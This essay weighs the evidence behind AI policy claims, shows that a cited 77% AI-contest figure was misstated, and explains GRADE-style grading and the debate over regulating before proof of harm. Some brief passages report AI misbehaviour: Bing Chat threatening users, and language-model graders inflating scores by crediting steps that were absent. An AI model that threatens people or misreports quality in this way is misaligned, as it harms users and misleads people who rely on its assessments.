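# Grading the strength of evidence behind claims in AI safety policy documents

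## What a policy claim rests on

Governments, legislatures and expert panels justify rules on artificial intelligence (AI) with factual claims, such as that AI systems can find security holes in software or that labels on AI-generated images reduce deception. They make these claims in policy documents, a term that covers reports, strategies, bills, regulations, consultation responses and official assessments. The evidence ranges from controlled experiments to a company's account of its own product, and readers often cannot tell which kind supports a claim. Medicine had a similar problem, and most bodies that write clinical guidelines now use a system called GRADE to rate how certain the evidence is before they recommend anything. Whether AI policy could do the same depends partly on what supports an ordinary policy claim.

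### One sentence, traced back

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is among the most careful AI policy documents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it for policymakers, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They write in the executive summary that in one competition "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. They repeat the figure in the box that opens their chapter on cyberattacks, and add that it placed the agent in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams.

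A reader checking this should first ask whether the source exists, since language models now produce references to works that nobody wrote. Bengio and colleagues cite two sources in the body of the chapter, and both are real. *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) is a news release from DARPA, the US military research agency that ran the contest. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the winning team's technical report, which describes the team's system and gives the final scores. Seven teams reached the final, and each entered an automated system that spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in open-source software and trying to repair them.

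Neither source supports the sentence. The 77% is DARPA's combined figure for all seven systems, which together found 54 of an announced 70 planted flaws. The best single system, the winner's, found 43 of the 70, or 61%.

The words "present in real software" are also inaccurate. The organisers planted the flaws in copies of real programs. Bengio and colleagues say so in the body of their chapter, which describes the 77% as flaws "introduced by the competition organisers", but their summary omits this qualifier. The omission matters because a percentage can be calculated only for the planted flaws, since nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. The seven systems also found 18 genuine flaws that the organisers had not planted, but we don't know what share of all the genuine flaws those were.

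The box's sentence about the ranking seems to combine two contests. Only 42 teams entered DARPA's contest, and the finalists' systems ran without human help. The box gives no reference for "top 5%", but the figure matches a different, 48-hour contest in March 2025, described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025). The best AI agent in that contest came 20th of 403 registered teams. However, 245 of those teams solved nothing, and the agent was in the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. The challenges were puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering, which is a different task from searching millions of lines of code.

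The published scores rest in turn on the contest's data. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the contest's database and the finalists' code. Several of them helped to build the winning system, so they have a stake in the result, though their findings are not especially flattering to the contest. Most of the planted flaws were hand-made imitations of known old bugs. Under favourable laboratory conditions, an ordinary fuzzer (a program that throws inputs at software until something crashes) found 34 of the flaws by itself, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs.

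| Flaws found | Share | What the number describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 of 70 | 77% | All seven systems together, original total | DARPA |
| 54 of 63 | 86% | All seven systems together, corrected total | DARPA |
| 43 of 70 | 61% | Best single system, original total | Kim and colleagues |
| 34 of 63 | 54% | An ordinary fuzzer, in the laboratory | Zhang and colleagues |

It is also hard to say how much of the score is due to AI as most readers understand the term. The team that came sixth overall found 41 flaws, almost as many as the winner, with a system built around conventional fuzzing and program analysis, in which language models had only a supporting role. However, the data may understate what two other strong systems could do, because they stopped working partway through the final and their low counts partly reflect those crashes.

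In peer review, other specialists read and criticise a paper and advise a journal or conference whether to accept it. Peer review would not have caught the error here, because the winning team's 61% was correct as printed. Somebody introduced the error later, when turning the sources into a policy sentence, and a journal's reviewers do not see that step. The sources also differ in whether they were reviewed. DARPA's page is a press release, and Kim and colleagues released their report themselves. The *SoK* paper began in February 2026 as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review or without it. It later passed review at USENIX Security, a leading conference that, according to Georgia Tech, accepted 362 of 3,028 submissions. Even for a reviewed paper, review does not guarantee that the work is sound. *Critically Appraised Topics (CATs) in Veterinary Medicine*, a guide for vets, warns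 against assuming that an article is sound because a journal published it.

Finally, the evidence may be out of date. News coverage of the final, such as Cybersecurity Dive's, used DARPA's original total of 70 planted flaws. DARPA has since corrected the total to 63, which raises the joint result to 86%. The correction is undated, so Bengio and colleagues may not have been able to see it. The pace of change is a bigger concern than the correction, because the teams found 37% of the planted flaws at the semifinal in August 2024 and more than doubled that share within a year. After the final, Cybersecurity Dive reports, DARPA offered $1.4 million in bonus prizes to finalists who used their systems to find and fix flaws in critically important software. Results from that work would test the claim more directly than the contest does.

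The broad point still holds. Automated systems that use AI do find genuine flaws, and the corrected joint figure is higher than the printed one. But a legislator who quoted the sentence in a debate would be wrong about who found the flaws and what kind of flaws they were, and would be citing a comparison with human teams from a different contest.

### Five kinds of claim

Policy documents mix at least five kinds of claim, and a study that is strong evidence for one may be almost no evidence for another. For example, a system's contest score is evidence about what it can do, but poor evidence about how often criminals use such systems or whether a rule would stop them.

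Some claims are about how common a harm is. Bengio and colleagues write that AI accounts for only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. To support a figure like that, researchers need a count over a known population, which they must specify. Here the population is flagged posts, which may differ from the posts nobody flagged. *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011), a table of evidence for clinicians, ranks "local and current random sample surveys (or censuses)" highest for this question and collections of individual cases near the bottom. Such cases show that a harm happens, but even a large number of them doesn't give a rate. The evidence on AI-assisted scams and non-consensual intimate images is roughly of this kind. Bengio and colleagues find the harm well documented but systematic data on its prevalence limited.

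A causal claim needs a comparison between groups that were and were not exposed to the supposed cause. One security company reported that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, at a time when attackers were taking up AI. Bengio and colleagues decline to attribute the rise to AI, since better detection could also increase the number of recorded attacks. The company's figure is observational. In an observational study, researchers record what happens without deciding who is exposed to what, so the exposed and unexposed groups may differ in other ways. In a randomized trial, half the participants are picked at random to get the AI tool, so a difference larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the tool. This is why *Quantitative Research Designs, Hierarchy of Evidence and Validity* places trials above descriptive research. But researchers cannot randomly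 assign AI tools to criminals, and for many AI harms observational studies are the best evidence anyone will get.

A claim that AI cannot yet do something needs much more evidence than a claim that it has done it. One clean success proves that the task is possible, but a failure proves rather little, because the testers may not have got the best out of the model. Petrov and Volkov give the example of a test on one class of memory flaw, where Meta's researchers reported a 5% success rate for AI and a Google team later reached 100% with straightforward changes to the software around the model. Setup can also make results differ from one test to the next. An agent that Petrov and Volkov's own organisation entered solved 19 of 20 challenges in the March contest, then 5 of 62 in another contest a week later, mainly because they had not set it up to work with external machines.

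A forecast has to rest on trends, models and the forecaster's past record, because no study can observe the future. Bengio and colleagues say it is plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. That is candid, but almost no outcome could count against it. A forecast that gives a quantity, a date and a probability is easier to grade because someone can score it later.

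Claims about whether a measure works are the most similar to claims in medicine, and the most practical to test with randomized trials. Bengio and colleagues write that labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation. Researchers can test this by showing labels to a random half of their participants. A systematic review is better still, because its authors search for all the studies on a question by a stated method and appraise each one, so nobody can rely only on the studies they prefer. Even then, what people tell a researcher after seeing a label may not match what they do on their phones at home.

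People in medicine learned to separate these questions after confusing them. From 1999, Australia's health research council used a four-level ranking of evidence designed for treatments, with systematic reviews of randomized trials at the top and case reports at the bottom. According to *Extending an evidence hierarchy to include topics other than treatment*, people came to apply the ranking to questions unrelated to treatment and to use a study's rank in place of an appraisal of the study itself, so the ranking had to be revised. *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* reverses the usual order when the aim is to discover something unexpected, putting the unusual single case first and the trial last. That order seems right for AI incidents too, because one well-documented case of a new kind of failure can be excellent evidence that the failure exists.

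More recently, *Matching the right study design to decision-maker questions* asked 29 experts to agree on preferred study designs for 28 types of question that decision-makers ask. They chose randomized studies for questions about benefits and about early, frequent harms, and modelling for questions about costs. A similar list would help AI policy writers, but they would still need to read how each study was done, because *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* reports that even trained methodologists often disagree about which design label a study should get.

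### What readers can see now

Bengio and colleagues give readers some help by putting an asterisk on references they call "industry-affiliated", meaning that a for-profit AI company published the work or that more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. For example, when they write that an attacker used one developer's models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, the asterisk shows that the figure comes from industry, and the reference list shows that it comes from the developer. But the asterisk only indicates who might have an interest in the result. A careful experiment and a promotional post both get one if a company published them, and neither of the references behind the 77% has one. Readers also have to turn to the reference list to tell a preprint by university researchers from a journal article.

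They describe the strength of the evidence in prose. In the introduction, they write that "the evidence base for these risks is uneven": some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical support, while others rest on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Later they use phrases like "strong evidence" and "limited evidence" and discuss evidence gaps. They come closest to grading an individual claim in a table of cyber threats, where they judge AI "very likely" to have contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes and give their reasons, but attach no probability to the phrase. The introduction, executive summary and chapter on cyberattacks don't rate individual claims on a defined scale, so the 77% figure looks as well supported as the claims around it.

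*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million policy documents in Overton, a large index of such documents, and found that only 7.7% cited scholarly work. 10.6% cited another policy document, which puts an extra step between a claim and its original evidence. Both figures are probably too low, because Overton counts only the references its software can recognise.

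Policy documents cite computer science particularly rarely. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) examined 18 million research publications from 2010 to 2019. Policy documents had cited 3.9% of them, but only 0.93% of those in mathematics and computer science. The paper's counts imply a rate of about 0.4% for conference papers, the form in which much AI research appears. Citations also take years to build up. Policy documents had cited 6.47% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.78% of those from 2019. The data stop in June 2020, before the present wave of AI policy, and the pattern may have changed. If it has not, policy citations of AI research build up over a decade, while the field changes month by month.

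### Where people part

People disagree more about how to grade evidence than about whether errors such as crediting one agent with the work of seven are acceptable. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine notes that GRADE assumes a systematic review already exists and is of limited use without one. Claims about a new AI model usually have no such review, so a grader has to adapt the method, find another, or accept that most claims will score low.

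People also disagree about who should do the grading. The *International AI Safety Report* relies on an independent writing team, with government nominees among its reviewers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, should do it. AI companies hold much of the relevant data, but they also have the most to gain or lose from the grade.

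The hardest disagreement is over how much evidence a rule needs. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can produce useless or harmful rules, but waiting can leave people unprotected. Grading the evidence does not resolve this dilemma, because two legislators can agree that the evidence for a claim is weak and still vote differently on the bill.

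## Grading AI claims as clinical guidelines do

The main argument for copying medicine is that legislators can debate a bill more usefully if someone has already rated the evidence and written down the reasons. When an AI policy document says "limited evidence", a reader can't tell whether the writer means one small study, a dozen studies that contradict each other, or good studies of a slightly different question. A writer who uses GRADE has to say which. A critic can then challenge that one judgement without redoing the whole review, and a minister can compare a claim about phishing with a claim about job losses, because both are rated on the same scale.

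The method might also have prevented the mistake about the 77%, because graders write down their question before they rate anything. A grader who had written "what share of the flaws in real software can one AI agent find?" would have had trouble answering it with a figure for seven systems and planted flaws.

Medicine turned to GRADE because guideline bodies had too many ways of grading evidence. *Developing WHO guidelines*, a paper on how the World Health Organization could use mathematical models, describes the earlier systems as a "confusing array". The GRADE Working Group began as an informal collaboration in 2000 to address this problem. According to the group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use GRADE.

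### How graders arrive at a rating

Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, breaks the question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For labels on AI-generated posts, the population might be adult social media users, the intervention a label, the comparison the same post without one, and the outcome whether people believe the post. (Core GRADE is a pared-down version of the system. In *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025), Guyatt explains that 20 years of separate papers had left the guidance out of date and poorly organised.)

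Graders then list the outcomes that matter to the decision and rate the evidence for each separately, since a set of studies can provide strong evidence on one outcome and weak evidence on another. For example, there might be good evidence on how labels affect belief and almost none on how they affect sharing. If a panel wants a single overall rating, it usually takes the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision, as Reed Siemieniuk and Gordon Guyatt explain in BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* (2017).

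Graders also have to decide what their certainty rating refers to, a step that *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls choosing the target. The Working Group defines certainty as how sure graders are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The same studies can therefore justify high certainty that labels have some effect and low certainty that the effect is big enough to matter.

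Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating. Evidence from observational studies starts with a low one because the groups being compared may differ in other ways, a problem called confounding. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured.

Graders can then take off one or two levels for each of five problems. One is risk of bias, which covers flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies, such as participants dropping out or assessors knowing who got the treatment. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest rating down in most cases when flawed studies dominate, meaning that they carry somewhere above 55% or 65% of the weight in the pooled result. In their example, a review of ways to get young children to eat vegetables, flawed trials carried 69% of the weight and the reviewers rated down.

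Inconsistency means that the studies' results conflict. Indirectness means that the researchers studied different people, a different intervention or a different outcome from the one in the claim. For example, a contest with planted flaws is indirect evidence for a claim about real software. Imprecision means that a panel would decide one way at the top of the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and another way at the bottom.

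Publication bias is the hardest to judge, because graders have to guess at studies they cannot see. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Outsiders could count the missing trials only because the regulator had a list. A grader looking at AI companies' tests of their own products would usually have no such list, and would have to rely on Guyatt and colleagues' advice to be suspicious of small studies with industry funding.

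Graders can also rate observational evidence up. One reason is a large effect, since confounding alone seldom produces one. If a risk at least doubles or halves, graders consider adding one level, and if it rises more than fivefold or falls by more than four-fifths, they consider adding two. A second reason is a dose-response gradient, where more exposure goes with more of the outcome. Confounding can produce a gradient too. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more. The last reason is confounding that would have worked against the effect, as when patients who got a drug were sicker to begin with and still did better. Core GRADE omits this last reason, though its users do consider the direction of bias before they rate down.

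The four ratings have fixed meanings, and many reviewers use fixed wording for each, as the systematic review *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* does.

| Rating | How close the estimate is to the truth | Wording for an important effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very likely similar | "increases" |
| Moderate | Probably close | "probably increases" |
| Low | Possibly a long way off | "may increase" |
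| Very low | Probably a long way off | "uncertain whether" it increases |

One example is the question of whether putting babies to sleep on their fronts, rather than their backs, increases sudden infant death. The critical outcome is death. Nobody could ethically run a trial, so the evidence is observational and starts with a rating of low. Guyatt and colleagues cite a systematic review that found the odds of death were about four and a half times as high for babies sleeping on their fronts (odds ratio 4.46, 95% confidence interval 2.98 to 6.68).

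Suppose the graders find that the studies were well run and that their results agree. They would not lower the rating for indirectness, because the studies measured death itself, or for imprecision, because even the low end of the ratio's interval is close to 3. The ratio is between 2 and 5, so they would raise the rating one level to moderate and write that front sleeping "probably increases" the risk of death. Although nobody ever ran a trial, a panel can then strongly recommend back sleeping, because turning a baby over is free and almost any parent who knew the figures would do it.

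### Why the recommendation comes separately

The last step in that example used facts unrelated to the quality of the studies. If turning a baby over had cost a family a year's income, the evidence would have been just as good, but the recommendation might have been weaker. GRADE therefore separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* describes two processes, in which reviewers rate the certainty and guideline panels decide the strength.

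A recommendation is for or against something, and it is either strong or conditional (some panels say "weak"). Siemieniuk and Guyatt explain that a strong recommendation implies that all or almost all informed people would choose the intervention, while a conditional one implies that their choices would differ, so doctor and patient need to talk it over. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) say that panels should make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, except in special circumstances.

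Panels use the Evidence to Decision framework to get from the rating to the recommendation. For each criterion in the framework, they write down a judgement and the evidence behind it. The criteria cover how large the benefits and harms are, how they balance, how much the people affected value each outcome, and how certain the evidence is. Depending on the decision, panels also consider cost, equity, acceptability and feasibility.

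Rating the certainty of evidence separately from the balance of benefits and harms is probably the most useful practice AI policy could borrow. For example, one legislator may oppose making chatbot companies check users' ages because the evidence of harm is thin, while another may oppose it because the checks would mean collecting identity documents from millions of adults. In an ordinary debate, these objections get mixed together, and people often present the privacy objection as doubt about the science. When the framework is filled in, the first legislator disputes the certainty rating and the second disputes the balance of benefits and harms, so new studies might change only the first legislator's mind.

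Conditional recommendations, however, do not transfer well to legislation. They work in a clinic because a patient can decline, but a law applies even to people who would have declined. Legislators would need some substitute for that choice, perhaps a pilot scheme or an expiry date.

### Claims that aren't about treatments

GRADE is best suited to questions about whether an intervention works, and most claims about AI are of other kinds. The GRADE Working Group also discourages "modified GRADE approaches", because many variants would bring back the confusion the system was meant to end.

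Grading can be inconsistent for claims about how common a harm is. *Prevalence of Diabetes in Low‐ and Middle‐Income Countries' Incarcerated Populations* states that no formal guidance exists for applying GRADE to reviews of prevalence, so reviewers improvise. *Prevalence of sexually transmitted infections among pregnant migrant and refugee women*, the plan for a forthcoming review, starts its evidence rating at low, while *Double Burden of Malnutrition Prevalence in Pregnant Women* starts at high. Two equally flawless sets of surveys could therefore receive grades two levels apart. Starting high seems better, since it makes little sense to penalise a survey for not being a trial. Either way, a government grading claims about the prevalence of deepfakes would first have to choose a starting point and state it.

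Forecasts and many risk estimates come from models. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, 2021) outlines how to rate such evidence, although detailed methods were still in development when it was written. *Certainty of the Global Burden of Disease 2019 Modelled Prevalence Estimates* provides an example. It assesses the credibility of each disease model, including its structure and calibration, and the quality of the evidence for its inputs. *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening* uses a simpler rule: a model's results start at the rating of its weakest main input. This rule would be harsh on AI forecasts. If one of an economic model's main inputs is an adoption rate from a single company's survey, the model's output would start no higher than the survey's rating, however sophisticated the mathematics.

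Claims about harm are often about an exposure that governments want to reduce, rather than a treatment that doctors want to offer. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, lists some guidance for this case, a version of the Evidence to Decision framework for environmental and occupational health.

Evidence from a study without a comparison group is normally rated very low, but Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that occur only in people who had the intervention. For example, bleeding and bowel perforation are so rare in people who have not just had a colonoscopy that researchers didn't need a comparison group to measure them. They followed more than 97,000 patients and found 1.64 cases of bleeding and 0.85 perforations per 1,000. Guyatt and colleagues consider those figures as good as a rigorous trial's. By the same logic, a good survey could establish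 how many pupils have had classmates make AI-generated nude images of them, because that harm can't happen without the technology. A claim that heavy chatbot use causes depression would need a comparison, because people also get depressed without chatbots.

CERQual is the branch of the system for interviews and other qualitative research. Graders judge whether a finding is "a reasonable representation of the phenomenon of interest" by looking at how well the researchers did the studies, whether the finding fits the data, how much data there is, and whether the setting is relevant. CERQual would suit a claim such as "victims of deepfakes often do not report them because they expect no help". Graders could use it to rate their confidence in that explanation, but not to estimate how many victims it applies to.

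A less laborious option is the Oxford levels of evidence, in which Howick and colleagues rank study designs from level 1 to level 5 separately for each type of question. A parliamentary researcher could use the table in an afternoon, and its row for prevalence solves the problem of the starting point. But a level mostly reflects the kind of study, and users have to make any adjustments for quality themselves, so the researcher would have much less to show a critic who asked why a claim got a 3. It seems sensible to use the Oxford table for triage and keep GRADE for the few claims on which a bill depends.

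### Who wants this for AI

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford comes closest to asking for AI claims to be graded this way. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani contrasts AI with public health, where officials score evidence with GRADE to decide whether it is fit for use in policy. Bommasani defines rigorous evidence broadly, as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, which can include theory and simulation as well as experiments. Bommasani notes that the *International AI Safety Report* relies on its writers to pick good sources by their originality, impact and transparency. This process selects sources without rating them.

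Bommasani and 19 other scholars took up the subject in "Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy", published in *Science* in July 2025. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani says an immediate challenge is to work out what counts as credible evidence, because fields differ. Health policy may rely on trial results, and economic policy on forecasts. Most of the paper's proposals aim to produce better evidence. The scholars want AI companies to be more open about how they reduce risks, and governments to give companies incentives to let outsiders test models before release. They also propose legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith, and government support for bodies that synthesise the evidence and help scientists reach a consensus.

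None of this is a grading scale, but some of it would make grading possible. The scholars want test results to be reported with the conditions of testing, such as how much time and access the testers had. A grader needs these details to judge risk of bias.

Machine-learning researchers have begun to try GRADE on their own field. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) reviews 2,289 studies of systems that decide how much computing power to spend on each input. It adapts GRADE's five reasons for rating down, and rates every claim that one family of methods outperforms another as low or very low. It starts these claims at low on the grounds that the comparisons are observational and that researchers choose which rival methods to compare their own with. The second reason is good, but the first is debatable, since a researcher who runs two systems on the same test questions controls the comparison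 much as an experimenter does. Also, if every claim in a field gets one of the bottom two ratings, the ratings are of little help to a reader who has to choose between the claims.

### Whether raters agree

GRADE would be less useful if its ratings depended on who made them. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had pairs of experienced reviewers independently grade the evidence in three systematic reviews. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

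| Review | Ratings compared | Agreement on overall rating | Agreement on precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs for bronchiolitis in children | 51 | kappa 0.44 | kappa 0.18 |
| Treatments for torn shoulder tendons | 24 | 58% of cases | kappa 0.19 |
| Pain relief for hip fracture | 36 | kappa 0.18 | kappa 0.21 |

These are poor figures for people with years of training. Raters in all three reviews had trouble judging precision because they first had to decide how large an effect would matter to a patient, and for many outcomes nobody has settled that. They also disagreed about whether "very low" meant bad evidence or no evidence. Both problems would be worse in AI policy, where no one has said how many percentage points of reduced belief in a fake video would justify a labelling law.

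Some teams reach higher agreement. *Efficacy of different intensities of percutaneous electrolysis for musculoskeletal pain* reports a kappa of 0.85 for its ratings of the evidence. That team graded one narrow topic, and its fixed rules for how many problems led to each rating probably helped. Hartling and colleagues worked with broad reviews, which are more like what a government would face, though their study is small and predates Core GRADE.

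Even careful graders can reach different answers from the same numbers. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* (2026) describes evidence on a malaria drug that included too few patients if graders assumed the drug cut the risk by 25%, but enough if they assumed 30%. Siemieniuk and Guyatt accept that GRADE is subjective and that two people may reasonably differ, but they claim that it is transparent. The malaria case partly supports this, because a reader can see which assumption changed the result and argue about it. A legislator who sees only the word "moderate" can't do that. Any government that adopted grading would therefore have to publish the reasons next to the rating, and it would also help to have two people rate independently and report where they differed.

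### Grading by machine

Software could apply the same rules every time and would make it practical to grade the many claims in AI policy. The GRADE Working Group is building an official tool called GRADErater. According to *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026), the developers wrote explicit decision rules for each part of the rating and had GRADE experts validate them. Humans are to oversee the ratings, and generative AI features will come later. The developers are still evaluating the first version and have not yet asked the Working Group for formal approval. In January, Guyatt (2026) wrote in *GRADE Meets AI* that no AI tool for this kind of work was yet trustworthy, affordable and easy enough for widespread use.

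Other teams give language models more of the job. In *GUIDE* (2026), a system for producing clinical guidelines, two AI agents rate the certainty of the evidence in parallel, and human experts step in when the ratings differ. The experts would miss any error that both agents made. Such errors are likely if models share a bias, and there is some evidence that they do. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* covers two studies that compared language models with people on a related task, scoring the quality of finished guidelines. The models gave higher scores than people did in both. In one study, of 54 documents, the gap was between 22 and 60 percentage points depending on the topic, and models tended to give credit for steps that the documents did not mention. In the other, a model cut the work from an hour and a half to under three minutes per guideline. Newer models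 may be stricter, but a grader that scores too generously is a bad fit for documents whose authors want their evidence to look strong.

The experiment closest to AI policy is Policy Atlas, a tool that Nesta, a British innovation foundation, built to help policymakers find evidence on what works. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* recounts that the developers first asked a language model to give each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users couldn't tell where they came from. The developers then narrowed the model's task to identifying the type of evidence in each document from its title and abstract. Fixed rules now convert that type into stars, ranking systematic reviews highest and expert opinion lowest, and penalizing causal studies with small samples.

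The best model Nesta tried, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, put 76.7% of 90 test documents in the category that human labellers had chosen. Stronger models have come out since, so that figure will probably improve. But even a better model would be limited by the tool's design, because a title and abstract show what kind of study someone ran and very little about how well they ran it. The stars are therefore closer to an Oxford level than to a GRADE rating. For a group of similar policies, the tool takes the highest qualifying score and then caps it if the evidence is sparse or comes from a single study. Nesta mentions no cap for studies that contradict each other, which a GRADE user would count as inconsistency. Nesta is open about the compromises, and the tool displays the model's reason for each classification, so users can see when it has gone wrong.

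### Evidence that isn't from trials

The most important objection for AI is that GRADE undervalues everything except randomized trials. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that critics have questioned whether trials should automatically rank higher. Hartling and colleagues ran into this problem while grading. GRADE starts a study that follows two groups forward in time and adjusts for their differences at the same level as one that measures a single group before and after, though the first is much less prone to bias. In the shoulder review, they rated the better designs higher anyway.

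In reply, *GRADE guidance 44* (Cuello-Garcia, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) points out that relying on trials alone is uncommon for public health measures and for harms. It explains how to compare trials with non-randomized studies, check whether their effects agree, and decide whether the non-randomized studies should complement the trials or replace them. Graders can also use ROBINS-I, a checklist for judging confounding study by study, so they don't have to mark every observational study down at the start. Guyatt and colleagues say that the final ratings should be the same either way, and that teams often use the checklist incorrectly.

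The reply works less well for modest effects than for dramatic ones like the one in infant sleep, and many harms from AI, if they are real, may be modest for each person and large only in total. Suppose that several good observational studies found that heavy use of companion chatbots raised the risk of self-harm in teenagers by 40%. That effect is too small to raise the evidence rating, which would stay at low unless the risk also rose steadily with use. Better evidence might never arrive, because no ethics committee would let researchers assign teenagers to heavy use. With tens of millions of users, the total harm could still be very large, but a panel following the usual rule could make only a conditional recommendation.

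## Waiting for proof of harm, or acting before it

When the evidence for an AI harm is rated low, a government still has to decide whether to wait for more. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced that decision in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI models to write and follow safety plans. Newsom vetoed it and said that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, he also said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Few people would object to either statement, but people disagree about what a government should do while the evidence is still coming in. Some want it to wait until someone demonstrates harm, and others want it to pass rules whose main purpose is to find out whether the harm is real.

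### The case for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics makes the economic argument most clearly in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, a 2025 submission to the White House science office. The Center argues that because AI has so many possible uses, rules written now will contain "targeting errors", forbidding some useful things and missing some harmful ones. It therefore recommends that regulators use existing laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, and gather data before writing new ones.

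The Center calls this "strategic forbearance" and justifies it with the idea of option value. A regulator who waits can still regulate later, with better information, but one who acts now gives up part of that choice, because a bad rule remains law, unlike a bad product, which loses its customers. This reasoning holds only if useful information arrives during the wait and any harm in the meantime is small or repairable. If the harm would be permanent, acting early also preserves options.

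The Center cites private human spaceflight as a precedent. In 2004 Congress postponed detailed safety rules for the industry for years, with an exception if a serious incident happened first. The Center credits this restraint with helping to produce reusable rockets and private space stations, and says that regulators now have enough flight data to write rules from evidence. But operators still had to tell passengers about the risks in writing, disclose their vehicles' safety records and obtain consent. The government also licensed launches and investigated accidents, so it was collecting information throughout. And the passengers had volunteered, unlike patients whose hospital loses its computers in an AI-assisted attack.

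Frazier (2026), in *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, argues from older history that America has prospered by letting a technology spread, fixing "proven harms through iterative intervention", and then extending whatever worked. The steamboat is a main example. When Congress finally responded to exploding boilers in 1838, it regulated the engineers instead of the boilers, and Frazier counts fourteen years of preventable deaths before Congress corrected the mistake.

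That is a good warning about badly aimed rules, but also about waiting. Congress considered a safety law in 1824, but it failed because the House "was not prepared in its present state of information to legislate". Fourteen years later the information was still poor, because neither the states nor the federal government had invested enough in understanding the explosions. Frazier accepts this and concludes that more measurement could have saved lives.

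The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, an earlier statement of the view, sets a high standard of proof. It requires any regulator to first demonstrate that a problem exists. The problem must be substantial and usually systemic, so a few isolated examples are not enough. That standard suits a claim that a harm is common, but it is too strict for a claim that a harm is possible.

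The view has influence in Washington. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) praises the White House's AI legislative framework for focusing on "harms rather than speculative risks". *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, delivered in the House in September 2025, contrasts America's "try-first" approach with European rules that treat entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent".

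Thierer also says that the evidence shows Europe's approach "devastated" its digital economy. People who demand proof of harm should meet the same standard when they claim that regulation does harm, and here they don't quite meet it. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, describe the findings from Europe as mixed. They report more consistent findings that uncertainty about regulation discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. The International Center for Law & Economics says that the cost of premature regulation "is not speculative" and cites an estimate of more than $1 trillion over ten years. But that estimate is for a patchwork of state privacy laws. In GRADE's terms it is indirect in two ways, because it concerns privacy instead of AI, and inconsistency between states instead of premature regulation.

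### What the field's evidence leaves out

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the fullest reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They regard evidence as indispensable, but argue that the AI field produces much more of it about some risks than about others, so a legislature that acts only on existing evidence will keep missing the less-studied ones.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had caused them. Nobody was hurt, but other developers lost a chance to learn from the failure. The point about disclosure is probably their best, because companies can withhold the same evidence that advocates of waiting want to see. Bengio and colleagues add that outsiders often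 don't know what data a model was trained on, what went wrong during development or how it did on internal tests, all of which its developers know.

Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily spot openly hateful statements from a chatbot and train it to stop making them, but models trained this way still use different words and associations for different groups of people, which is harder to detect. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) meant to assess harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. An official who relied on them might mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

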